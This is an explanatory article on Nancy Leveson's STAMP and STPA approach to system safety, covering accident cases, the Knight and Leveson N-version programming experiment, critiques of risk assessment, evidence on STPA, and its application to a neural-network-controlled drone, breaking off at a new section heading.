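# Nancy Leveson's systems approach to safety (STAMP and STPA) and its application to AI

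## Why Leveson says reliable parts do not make a safe system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies accidents in systems that depend on software, such as aircraft, spacecraft, medical devices and chemical plants. She finished her doctorate in 1980, at about the time engineers began to let computers control dangerous equipment directly. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says she has worked in safety engineering for 40 years and has degrees in mathematics, management and computer science, plus graduate work in psychology. Her main argument is that accidents in such systems come more often from inadequate control of the whole system than from broken parts. She based an accident model, STAMP, and a method for finding hazards, STPA, on that argument.

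Leveson's best-known early work concerns the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. She and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. Programming errors played a part, but the manufacturer had also removed the hardware interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam on an earlier model, the Therac-20. One of the same errors existed in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but hurt nobody. Operators of the Therac-25 originally had to enter treatment settings twice. After they complained, the manufacturer let them confirm the values with the return key, and they soon pressed it without looking. Groce, reviewing one of Leveson's later books, highlights her lesson that a usable interface may be unsafe.

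Leveson set out her approach in three books. *Safeware* (1995) covers system safety and computers, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) presents STAMP and STPA, and *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023) is the most recent. She distinguishes safety from reliability throughout her work. A September 2025 report on hospital software, included in her MIT group's publication list, still gives separating the two as one of three practices that a safety programme needs.

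### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson gives several ordinary words strict definitions. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, including death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or leaked data. Castor (2020), a software researcher who took notes on one of her keynotes, remarks on how much she includes. An accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when combined with bad conditions in the system's surroundings. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state whether or not they collide. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. A component that meets a bad specification has therefore not failed.

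In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs gave off spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such a signal meant touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines when it arrived, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

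Leveson describes a US Navy case in her 2024 talk, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*. Aircraft were ferrying missiles from one place to another, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. No component had failed. The pilot followed the plan, and the software made the substitution its designers intended, which might have been useful in combat. A more reliable launcher would still have fired the live missile.

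A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while it releases toxins into the neighbourhood. Leveson considers safety an emergent property of the whole system. It arises from how the parts interact, so nobody can determine it by examining a valve or a program alone.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written control programs and switched the signals to red whenever they disagreed. If the programs disagreed every hour, the railway would be very unreliable but still safe. The same is true of people. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not fit the situation, while operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant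 followed their training, and doing so contributed to the accident. Designers sometimes have to trade reliability against safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so does more damage.

Leveson accepts that parts break and cause accidents, but she argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A reliability engineer might object that this depends on a narrow definition of failure, and that the Mars lander's bad specification should count as a failure too. Changing the definition would not change the engineering problem. Engineers can measure the rate at which a part wears out and protect against it with a spare. A mistaken requirement has no such rate, and a spare built to the same requirement repeats the mistake.

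### What the older methods assume

Most safety analysis uses tools that Leveson says are 50 to 75 years old. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each part and works forwards to the effects of its failure. In probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst assigns a probability to each failure and combines these to estimate the probability of an accident, multiplying them when two parts must both fail.

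All of these split a system into pieces, study the pieces and add up the results. In her 2024 talk, Leveson says this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not interact through feedback loops. She thinks these assumptions were reasonable for simple electromechanical systems, but that software, people and new designs violate all of them.

Backup safeguards can fail together when their failures are not independent. Before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 2,000 people, the plant's vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation at the same time. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson traces this to engineering and management decisions with common causes, so multiplying the separate probabilities of failure would have made it seem far less likely than it was. Human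 checks can also fail together. On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized with the loss of 193 lives, the first officer was supposed to confirm that a crewman had closed the bow doors, but he left early to keep to the schedule, and the crewman was asleep. Identical copies of software offer no independence, because software does not wear out and every copy contains the same design errors.

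The assumption that parts behave the same way alone as they do together fails whenever a requirement is right for one setting but wrong for another. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked well on that rocket, but its reuse on the Ariane 5 led to the destruction of the first one. The assumption also fails for people. An analyst who only asks how a pilot might depart from procedure will overlook how the cockpit affects what the pilot does. For example, it can leave the crew mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in.

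Feedback loops can contribute to accidents even in simple hardware. Leveson describes an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve, which the operator was to open if the first one stuck. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, it stayed shut, but the indicator lights came on because the circuit detected only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and there was an explosion. A risk assessment had correctly rated the probability of both valves failing at once as low. Only the first valve failed, but the backup did not help because the decision to open it depended on a false signal about the first.

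Failure rates come from older systems, so they can be irrelevant to a new design that adds a feature or switches to computer control. The way a system is used also changes after it enters service, and Leveson holds that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk.

### The experiment on independent programs

N-version programming is meant to avoid the errors that copies of a single program would share. Several teams write programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output is used. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight, then at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption.

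Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same aerospace company specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

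Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published for each one imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

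The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when numerical precision is limited. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same errors as others. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

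Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the experiment in print. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance test too short and the problem too small for real diversity, and said that their own more disciplined experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They said the students had done their own testing before the 200-case acceptance test, which served only as a screen. They also argued that the latest UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed the algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

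Their most important answer concerned what to count. The UCLA group had counted identical faults in the program text and found few. A voter, however, compares outputs, and two quite different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. NASA researchers had, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by David Eckhardt and colleagues, Kelly among them, and they too rejected it. The reply compares the experiments:

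| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three voting | Independent failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | No |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | No |
| UCLA (Kelly) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| UCLA (Avizienis and Lyu) | 6 | 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

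The reply is weaker on the use of students. Knight and Leveson guess that professionals' errors would resemble one another at least as much as students' errors do, but they have no data to show it. They also repeat that their result holds for one application and may not extend to others.

A short calculation shows what the false assumption costs. Let each version fail on a fraction *p* of inputs. Three voting versions go wrong when at least two of them fail, and there are three possible pairs, so under independence the system's failure rate is about 3*p*². With *p* = 0.0007 that gives 0.0000015. The observed rate was 0.00004, about 27 times higher. Knight and Leveson reckon that a million of their unusual inputs might correspond to 20 years of service. On that scale the estimate promises one failure in about 13 years, and the real system would fail every six months. The same sum for the NASA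 programs gives an excess of only about two, so the size of the penalty varies a great deal. (The formula treats all versions as equally reliable, which if anything understates the gap.)

Voting still cut the failure rate roughly 17-fold in the Knight and Leveson data and 30-fold in NASA's. Knight and Leveson never said that nobody should use it, but they objected to relying on it for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that US regulators ask of critical aircraft systems. At that level, even a small dependence between failures can greatly increase the failure rate. Three parts that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together once in a billion uses if their failures were independent. If one per cent of each part's failures instead come from a cause that disables all three, the system fails about once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 times as often. Butler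 and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for failures so rare.

Language models have revived the question of whether several versions of a program are more reliable than one, because they make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. Anyone who hopes to improve reliability this way has to measure how often the versions fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson did. Leveson prefers to remove the hazard altogether, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on her group's website, ranks redundancy below this approach.

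### The case against probabilistic risk assessment

Analysts can relax the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers already search for common failure modes. But Leveson also objects to probabilistic risk assessment because she thinks it leaves out the most important causes of accidents. Design errors enter the calculation only indirectly, through the failure rates of parts. Nobody knows how to obtain a failure probability for a flawed requirement or a poor safety culture, so analysts leave these out or invent a number. She argues that if engineers knew enough about a design flaw to measure it, they would do better to fix it.

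She also says that the method performs badly in practice. In her 2024 talk, she said that every accident she has seen had a risk assessment showing that it could not happen. But because she studies accidents, she mostly sees the assessments that turned out wrong. Her experience therefore shows that low risk estimates can be wrong, but not how often they are.

Her other evidence would be stronger. She says that two scientific evaluations, one in the 1980s and one in 2002, found results that varied by three to four orders of magnitude. If that is right, one team may expect an accident once in a million years while another expects the same accident once in a thousand, or once in a hundred. She names neither evaluation in the talk, but she makes the same complaint in her 2019 paper, *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, and cites two sources. One is her book *Safeware*, which was published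 in 1995 and so can only cover the earlier evaluation. The other is *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), the final report of a European project called ASSURANCE.

ASSURANCE dealt with chemical plants, so its results apply to software-heavy systems only by extension. The people behind it did not oppose risk assessment. The project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, calls it "a powerful tool" for controlling major accidents. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Amendola and Fiori point out that authorities already use quantified risk in many decisions, and conclude that analysts must manage the uncertainty better. A spread of three or four orders of magnitude is hard to manage. It is a reason to distrust any single estimate, but giving up numerical estimates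 altogether would need further argument.

Defenders also make the practical point that budgets are limited and someone has to decide which dangers to deal with first. The usual tool is the risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood whose cells run from low to high risk. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, concedes that such matrices are subjective but says they only support decisions. On this view, a risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth.

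In a 2019 paper, Leveson accepts that engineers need to set priorities but criticizes the way they estimate likelihood. Her main example is the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, which rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Leveson objects that redundancy doesn't protect against design errors and that rigorous development doesn't correct wrong requirements. An STPA analysis of the same helicopter found realistic ways for each of the "improbable" failures to occur. In a second case, the owners of a naval vessel ignored an STPA analysis and put the ship into service, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says only that the accident "sounds like" a scenario in the analysis, and she describes all this evidence as anecdotal.

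She proposes to keep the matrix and change what goes into it. Engineers should rate hazards instead of part failures, and replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. Her simplest scale has four steps:

1. Design can eliminate the cause.
2. Design can reduce or control it.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

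For a NASA study of crewed space missions, Leveson's group scored possible safeguards in a similar way and combined the scores with severity to rank hundreds of candidate designs. So Leveson does use numbers, but she does not present them as frequencies. With US Army support, Yoo and Gregorian (2021) took the idea further in *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix*.

Leveson acknowledges only some of the replacement's weaknesses. She admits that it assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, and argues that this is better than assuming old failure rates will hold for new systems. That is plausible, but she does not test it, and experts who misjudge likelihoods may misjudge controls too. A regulator also cannot use a ranking to check whether a design meets an absolute limit, such as one failure in a billion hours. Leveson would reply that nobody can honestly calculate this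 for a system full of software. Her scheme can still rank only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, and she relies on STPA to find them.

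## How STAMP and STPA work, and how well they find hazards

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen because nothing enforced a safety constraint, which is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid hazards. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a given value. A broken valve, a wrong software requirement or a manager who puts off maintenance can each cause a violation.

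### The control loop

Leveson bases STAMP on the feedback loop used in control engineering. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The feedback updates the controller's process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. A person's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be only a few stored variables. A control algorithm, or a person's judgement, then uses the model to choose the next command. The model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a software flaw, or it can become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late (Leveson, 2026, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*).

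John Thomas, who works at MIT and developed STPA with Leveson, gives four conditions for control in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it. These conditions go back to the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. Thomas says that accidents happen when they do not hold. Nearly any accident fits that description, so fitting it is little evidence for STAMP. A better test is whether analysts who use STAMP find dangers that others miss.

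The same loop describes organisations. Managers control operators through procedures and training, and get feedback from reports. Regulators control companies through rules and inspections. Leveson adds three management terms to the loop: a controller has responsibilities, its commands represent its authority, and feedback helps to hold it accountable. The control structure is a diagram of all the controllers, from machine to regulator, with their commands and feedback.

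Leveson's example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance increased the heat when it was already too high. They thought the start-up was going too slowly, had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and took the alarms to be normal. Higher up, the company had changed the catalyst's composition since the tests that showed it did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, and nobody repeated the tests. Government inspectors mainly checked that Shell had the right documents. The safety devices worked as designed, but one made things worse by closing the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas.

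### Warsaw in four steps

In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a very wet runway. Thrust reversers help to slow an aircraft on the ground by redirecting engine thrust forwards, but they are dangerous in the air. The A320's software therefore blocked them until it detected signs of a landing, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) explains that the wheels hydroplaned, sliding on a film of water, and that the software did not register the landing. The reversers stayed locked when the pilots tried to use them, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill, killing two people.

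In her 2024 talk, Leveson draws this accident as a control loop with one hazard, inadequate deceleration after landing. This example is enough to work through the four steps of STPA.

**Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards.** The losses are death or injury (L1) and damage to the aircraft (L2). The hazard Leveson names is that the aircraft does not slow down enough after landing (H1). The software was meant to prevent a second hazard, reverse thrust in flight (H2). Either hazard can lead to both losses. Analysts record these links so they can trace every later finding back to a loss.

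**The second step is to draw the control structure.** The flight crew are at the top, the software is below them, and the engines and reversers are at the bottom. The crew command reverse thrust through the software, which either passes the command on or blocks it. Sensors on the landing gear report weight and wheel speed to the software. The crew also have feedback that the software lacks, because they can see the runway and feel the touchdown. At Warsaw the two controllers therefore had different process models. The pilots knew they had landed, but the software still registered the aircraft as airborne. A fuller diagram would put the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator above the crew.

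**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA has four types, and the analyst checks every command in the diagram against each of them. For the software's command to deploy the reversers, they might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not deploy the reversers when the crew command them after touchdown | H1 |
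| Given | The software deploys the reversers while the aircraft is in the air | H2 |
| Wrong timing | The software deploys the reversers when too little runway remains to stop | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The software stows the reversers before the aircraft has slowed enough | H1 |

**Step 4: write the loss scenarios.** A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe command might have no effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort scenarios into four classes, according to where the loop goes wrong. If the reversers stay shut after touchdown, the possibilities include:

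1. The feedback is correct but the software responds wrongly. For example, one main landing gear reports weight, and the algorithm waits for both.
2. The feedback is misleading. The wheels slide instead of spinning, so the software's process model stays at "in the air", as happened at Warsaw.
3. The software sends the command, but a broken wire stops it from reaching the reversers.
4. The reversers receive the command but have jammed.

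An engineer looking for failed parts would find the broken wire and the jam. The other two scenarios need no failure at all.

Analysts derive safety constraints by inverting the unsafe control actions. The software must deploy the reversers within a set time when the crew command them after touchdown, and it must never deploy them in flight. To prevent the Warsaw scenario, it must also recognise a landing when the wheels are not spinning. Designers could meet this requirement by adding another source of evidence, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. But making the landing criteria easier to satisfy increases the danger that the software will release the reversers in the air. Designers can identify this conflict through the analysis, but they still have to resolve it.

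The crew's commands need the same analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the weight switches from activating, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. A constraint on the software alone would not cover this case, because the crew also need to know whether the reversers have deployed before they add power.

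CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the same model to accidents that have already happened. Investigators ask which controls in the structure should have prevented the accident. They then ask why each controller's actions seemed right at the time, as Leveson did for the operators, managers and inspectors at Moerdijk.

### Comparisons with older methods

A fair test of STPA needs analysts who do not know what went wrong, because anyone who knows how the Warsaw landing ended can easily write the wet-runway scenario.

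In her 2024 talk, Leveson refers to hundreds of evaluations and says that all of them favour STPA, and that all those that measured effort found it needed "orders of magnitude fewer resources". In the handbook, she says that STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more. In her 2026 article, she is more cautious about how STPA compares with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the standard method in the process industry. A HAZOP team asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature in a plant deviated from its intended value. Leveson writes that "very few scientific comparisons have been made" between the two methods, and that many published comparisons were between HAZOP experts and STPA beginners.

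She considers a 2022 blind study by Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas the best of them. It examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. An expert HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified that a seal gas valve needed to close when a reactor called the methanator shut down. A separate STPA team then analysed the system using only information from before the plant started, without knowing about the fire. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes and the corrective actions. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time, which suggests it used under a quarter of the working hours.

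That is a good result, but it comes from one system and one incident. The choice of case also favoured STPA, because HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so STPA could only match or beat it on that point. Leveson lists eleven kinds of problem that the HAZOP team did not consider adequately, such as conflicting commands and missing feedback, but she does not say what the STPA team missed. Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also co-developed STPA.

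Thomas also led the evaluation by aviation authorities, described in Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. About 20 experts took part from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation organisation and NASA. They chose the evaluation questions, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard safety process. They then compared their findings with events in service that they had not known about.

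In *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, vanHoudt and Thomas (2025) report that 87% of survey respondents said safety assessments should include STPA, and the rest gave no answer. Asked whether STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These are the opinions of people who had just taken a course in STPA and had not been given equal time with a competing method. The agencies did not take official positions.

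The engine-control case in the same project is stronger evidence. Some aircraft have software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground, because the thrust could push the aircraft off the runway. The same command could be catastrophic in flight. The STPA analysts found that the software could wrongly register that the aircraft was on the ground and an engine was stuck. They also found that moving the thrust levers unusually fast could, in certain conditions, shut down both engines without any component failing. The systems were certified and in service.

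Software of this kind shut down both engines on aircraft in 2016 and 2018, without causing an accident. In the 2018 case, the aircraft landed, but the crew could not restart the engines, and mechanics found no failed part. Van Houdt and Thomas say the flaws exactly match the STPA findings. Thomas and Van Houdt report that Rolls-Royce had applied STPA to an equivalent system in 2014, after two years of flight testing, and had found a catastrophic common-mode failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. This prediction came before the shutdowns, so it did not rely on hindsight, but it concerned a different system with the same function. Thomas and Van Houdt also do not say how many other predicted scenarios have never occurred.

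The trials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested whether regulators could learn the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, with 59 participants. Participants learned the concepts and found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked, and they saw STPA as a complement to existing reviews. Thomas ran these sessions too, and they offered only a basic introduction.

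In a pilot study at Google, Thomas and two Google employees, Theo Klein and Garrett Holthaus, report that 26 engineer-hours of STPA exposed seven critical flaws in a software design that had already passed review and was ready to ship. They estimate that finding the flaws later would have taken weeks or months, and they say the fixes prevented a major outage for all users in a region. Nobody spent the same amount of time applying a different method to the design, so the result shows that STPA was quick and useful there, but not that it was better than the alternatives. It is also impossible to verify directly that the outage would have happened without the fixes.

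Researchers outside Leveson's circle report more mixed results. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment of the Loviisa Nuclear Power Plant* (Koivisto, 2025) applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at a Finnish plant. STPA identified all 40 failure modes that the existing failure mode analysis had listed for 27 components, and it described operator errors in more detail than the existing risk model. But Koivisto concluded that it seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". STPA also produced many scenarios with no built-in way to rank them, which is a problem at a finished plant, where it is not possible to fix everything.

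Koivisto's system was simple and had no automated control, so it resembled the equipment the older methods were designed for. The result agrees with Leveson's claim about coverage but not with her claim about cost. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) found that STPA and failure mode analysis gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system, a more favourable case for STPA. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* credits HAZOP with established tools and standards, and STPA with a well-defined syntax and a model that helps designers.

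The evidence therefore supports the claim that STPA can find dangerous interactions between software, people and equipment that competent teams using older methods have missed. It does not support Leveson's stronger claim that every comparison favours STPA. Most of the evidence comes from studies that Thomas led or co-wrote. Independent teams could test STPA better by choosing systems before any accident is known, giving STPA and the older method equal hours, and counting the hazards each misses.

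### How much depends on the analyst

STPA can also go badly wrong. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded project in which talented, experienced engineers had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with poor results. They scored the work against SAE J3307, a standard from the engineering body SAE that sets out what a team must do to claim a compliant STPA. Of the 70 items, 57 scored 0 (not addressed), ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3 (fully addressed), and two did not apply. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its required activities.

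Thomas and Young name three contributing causes: the team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviews and quality checks. They acknowledge that SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. They also say that without the standard, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work".

The risk in that reasoning is that if supporters credit every success to the method and blame every failure on the people using it, no result can count against the method. A published standard reduces the risk, because it fixes what counts as doing STPA before anyone sees the outcome. But J3307 measures whether a team carried out the steps, and a team could do so and still miss a fatal scenario. The auditors are also insiders. William Young created the security version of STPA, and Thomas teaches the method and facilitates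 projects. The remedies they propose include more training, facilitators and certified practitioners.

The need for expertise also complicates the claims about how much time STPA takes. Thomas says proper training takes about 40 hours, and Thomas and Van Houdt say that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large projects. Google's 26 hours may be realistic for a team that already has such people. An organisation without them would need much more time for its first analysis.

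No method, including STPA, allows even an expert team to show that its list of hazards is complete. STPA makes part of the search systematic, since an analyst can check that every command in the diagram has an entry for all four types. But the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be dangerous, and a controller missing from the diagram produces no entries. In his tutorial, Thomas shows Leveson's chart of possible causes with a note that it is "not intended to be complete". At Moerdijk, everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, and analysts who shared that belief could easily have left the reaction out. Leveson goes too far when she writes in the handbook that including software and operators ensures the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses".

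Blind comparisons cannot settle the matter either, because they reveal hazards that one team missed but not those that both missed. The NRC staff were concerned about applications for safety systems without diverse designs, where the safety case rests largely on a claim that STPA or a similar method has found all significant hazards. The staff said they did not yet know how to judge the competence of the people making such a claim. Before accepting it, they wanted assurance comparable to what the current rules provide, plus an extra margin for their own inexperience with the method.

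## What Leveson and her MIT colleagues have said and done about AI

Leveson has said little about AI. Her most explicit remarks oppose its use in nuclear command and control, the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders to launch weapons. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she writes that these systems should use only the most rigorous development practices, which rules out "unassurable technologies like AI". She thinks such systems have avoided disaster mostly because their designers were conservative. For example, the safeguards against accidental detonation use simple mechanical devices and avoid software. She worries that the military will find new technology too tempting, and says people use AI because it is "sexy" and because those who do not understand it "assume it will provide miracles".

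In the same essay, she presents STPA as a way to handle complex military software. Analysts applied it to the US missile defence system in 2005, just before deployment, and found ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident even with every component working as intended. In a disguised version of one scenario, an operator switches off all the rules for marking a radar track as inactive. Old tracks then stay active, so a mistaken "weapons free" command would enable the launch station even with no threat in the sky.

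Leveson does not extend this confidence to AI. She says that trustworthy AI is impossible for the foreseeable future "despite using new analysis and design approaches", which would include her own. She doesn't explain why AI is different, but her account of the Space Shuttle's software suggests one reason. She credits its low error rate partly to detailed requirements that its developers wrote before any code. In machine learning, engineers supply examples or rewards, and much of the program's behaviour results from training.

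Her later remarks are shorter. In 2023, she and Thomas asked how engineers would assure that an AI component meets its safety requirements, and left the question to future research. The first 11 chapters of her *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023) include one on software and one on the role of people, but none on AI. In her 2024 talk, she listed extending STPA to machine learning as new research. Her January 2026 white paper on healthcare deals only with automation in general. The essay, the talk and the white paper do not discuss language models, or AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Her 2019 verdict concerned nuclear weapons and came before today's language models, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks about AI in general.

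The white paper is still relevant to AI that works under human supervision. Leveson says that designers keep people in automated systems to handle events nobody planned for. She says this works only if people get information showing that something is wrong, get it early enough to act, and have some way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment and left highly trained operators without the instruments and controls they needed.

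### An aircraft flown by a neural network

The MIT group's clearest study of machine learning found a problem with the first of those conditions. Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas analysed the XQ-58A, a jet-powered drone. In July 2023, it became the first drone in the US military's largest size class to fly under the control of machine learning agents. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) summarises the analysis, which they published in 2023.

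Each agent is a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, a method called deep reinforcement learning. It receives the aircraft's state, the safety limits and information about outside objects. It commands the throttle, roll rate and normal acceleration, which is how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down.

The test team had already put several safeguards in place. The aircraft's flight computer clipped any command that was too large, and disabled the agent if the aircraft went beyond set limits on speed or altitude. The developers had trained the agent in simulation to stay within the limits, and a separate mechanism made it disable itself if it exceeded them. The remote pilot could also disable it at any time. Over three sessions totalling 11 days, including training in STPA, the analysts treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether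 these safeguards could cope.

In their control structure, a test conductor coordinates the human operators by voice. The remote pilot can fly the aircraft or turn its autonomy mode on and off. The agent sends commands to the flight computer, which limits them and moves the control surfaces. If the agent has to stop, another program levels the aircraft and hands control to the remote pilot.

The analysts found that the command limiters checked the size of each command but not how commands combined. The agent could order a roll and a pull that were each within limits but unsafe together. It could also roll the aircraft left and right in growing swings, because the limiters took no account of earlier commands. Both are unsafe control actions of the "given" type. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as oversized commands.

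The automatic cut-off's limits were hard to change, so the team could test it only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable, so that testers could set an artificial floor well above the ground and check the cut-off there. They also said that testers should take part in the design earlier.

The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The pilot could see whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on while the agent was not in control. A pilot who misunderstood this might wait for the agent to correct a problem when the agent was not flying the aircraft. The recommended change was to show the agent's status unambiguously.

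Bowers and Thomas use a teaching example based on the X-47B, a drone that can land on aircraft carriers, to show how mismatched information can cause an accident. The software detects sideways slip at altitude, infers a strong crosswind at the landing site, and aborts the landing even though fuel is low. The remote operator has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable, and so expects the aircraft to land and does not force it down in time. If the operator requests another landing, the software aborts again.

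All three problems with the XQ-58A were in the equipment around the agent, and none required a part to break. Because the analysts treated the agent as a black box, their findings hold however the network works inside. For the same reason, they could not say how likely the agent was to make a dangerous manoeuvre, or what in its training might cause one. The approach also works only if somebody can specify the dangerous behaviour well enough to block it. Engineers can measure altitude and speed easily, but unsafe combinations of commands are harder to define.

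These were recommendations, and the design was already fixed. The team could cover some of the gaps with test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call that approach "heavy handed" and recommend using STPA during design instead.

### A drone that lands by camera

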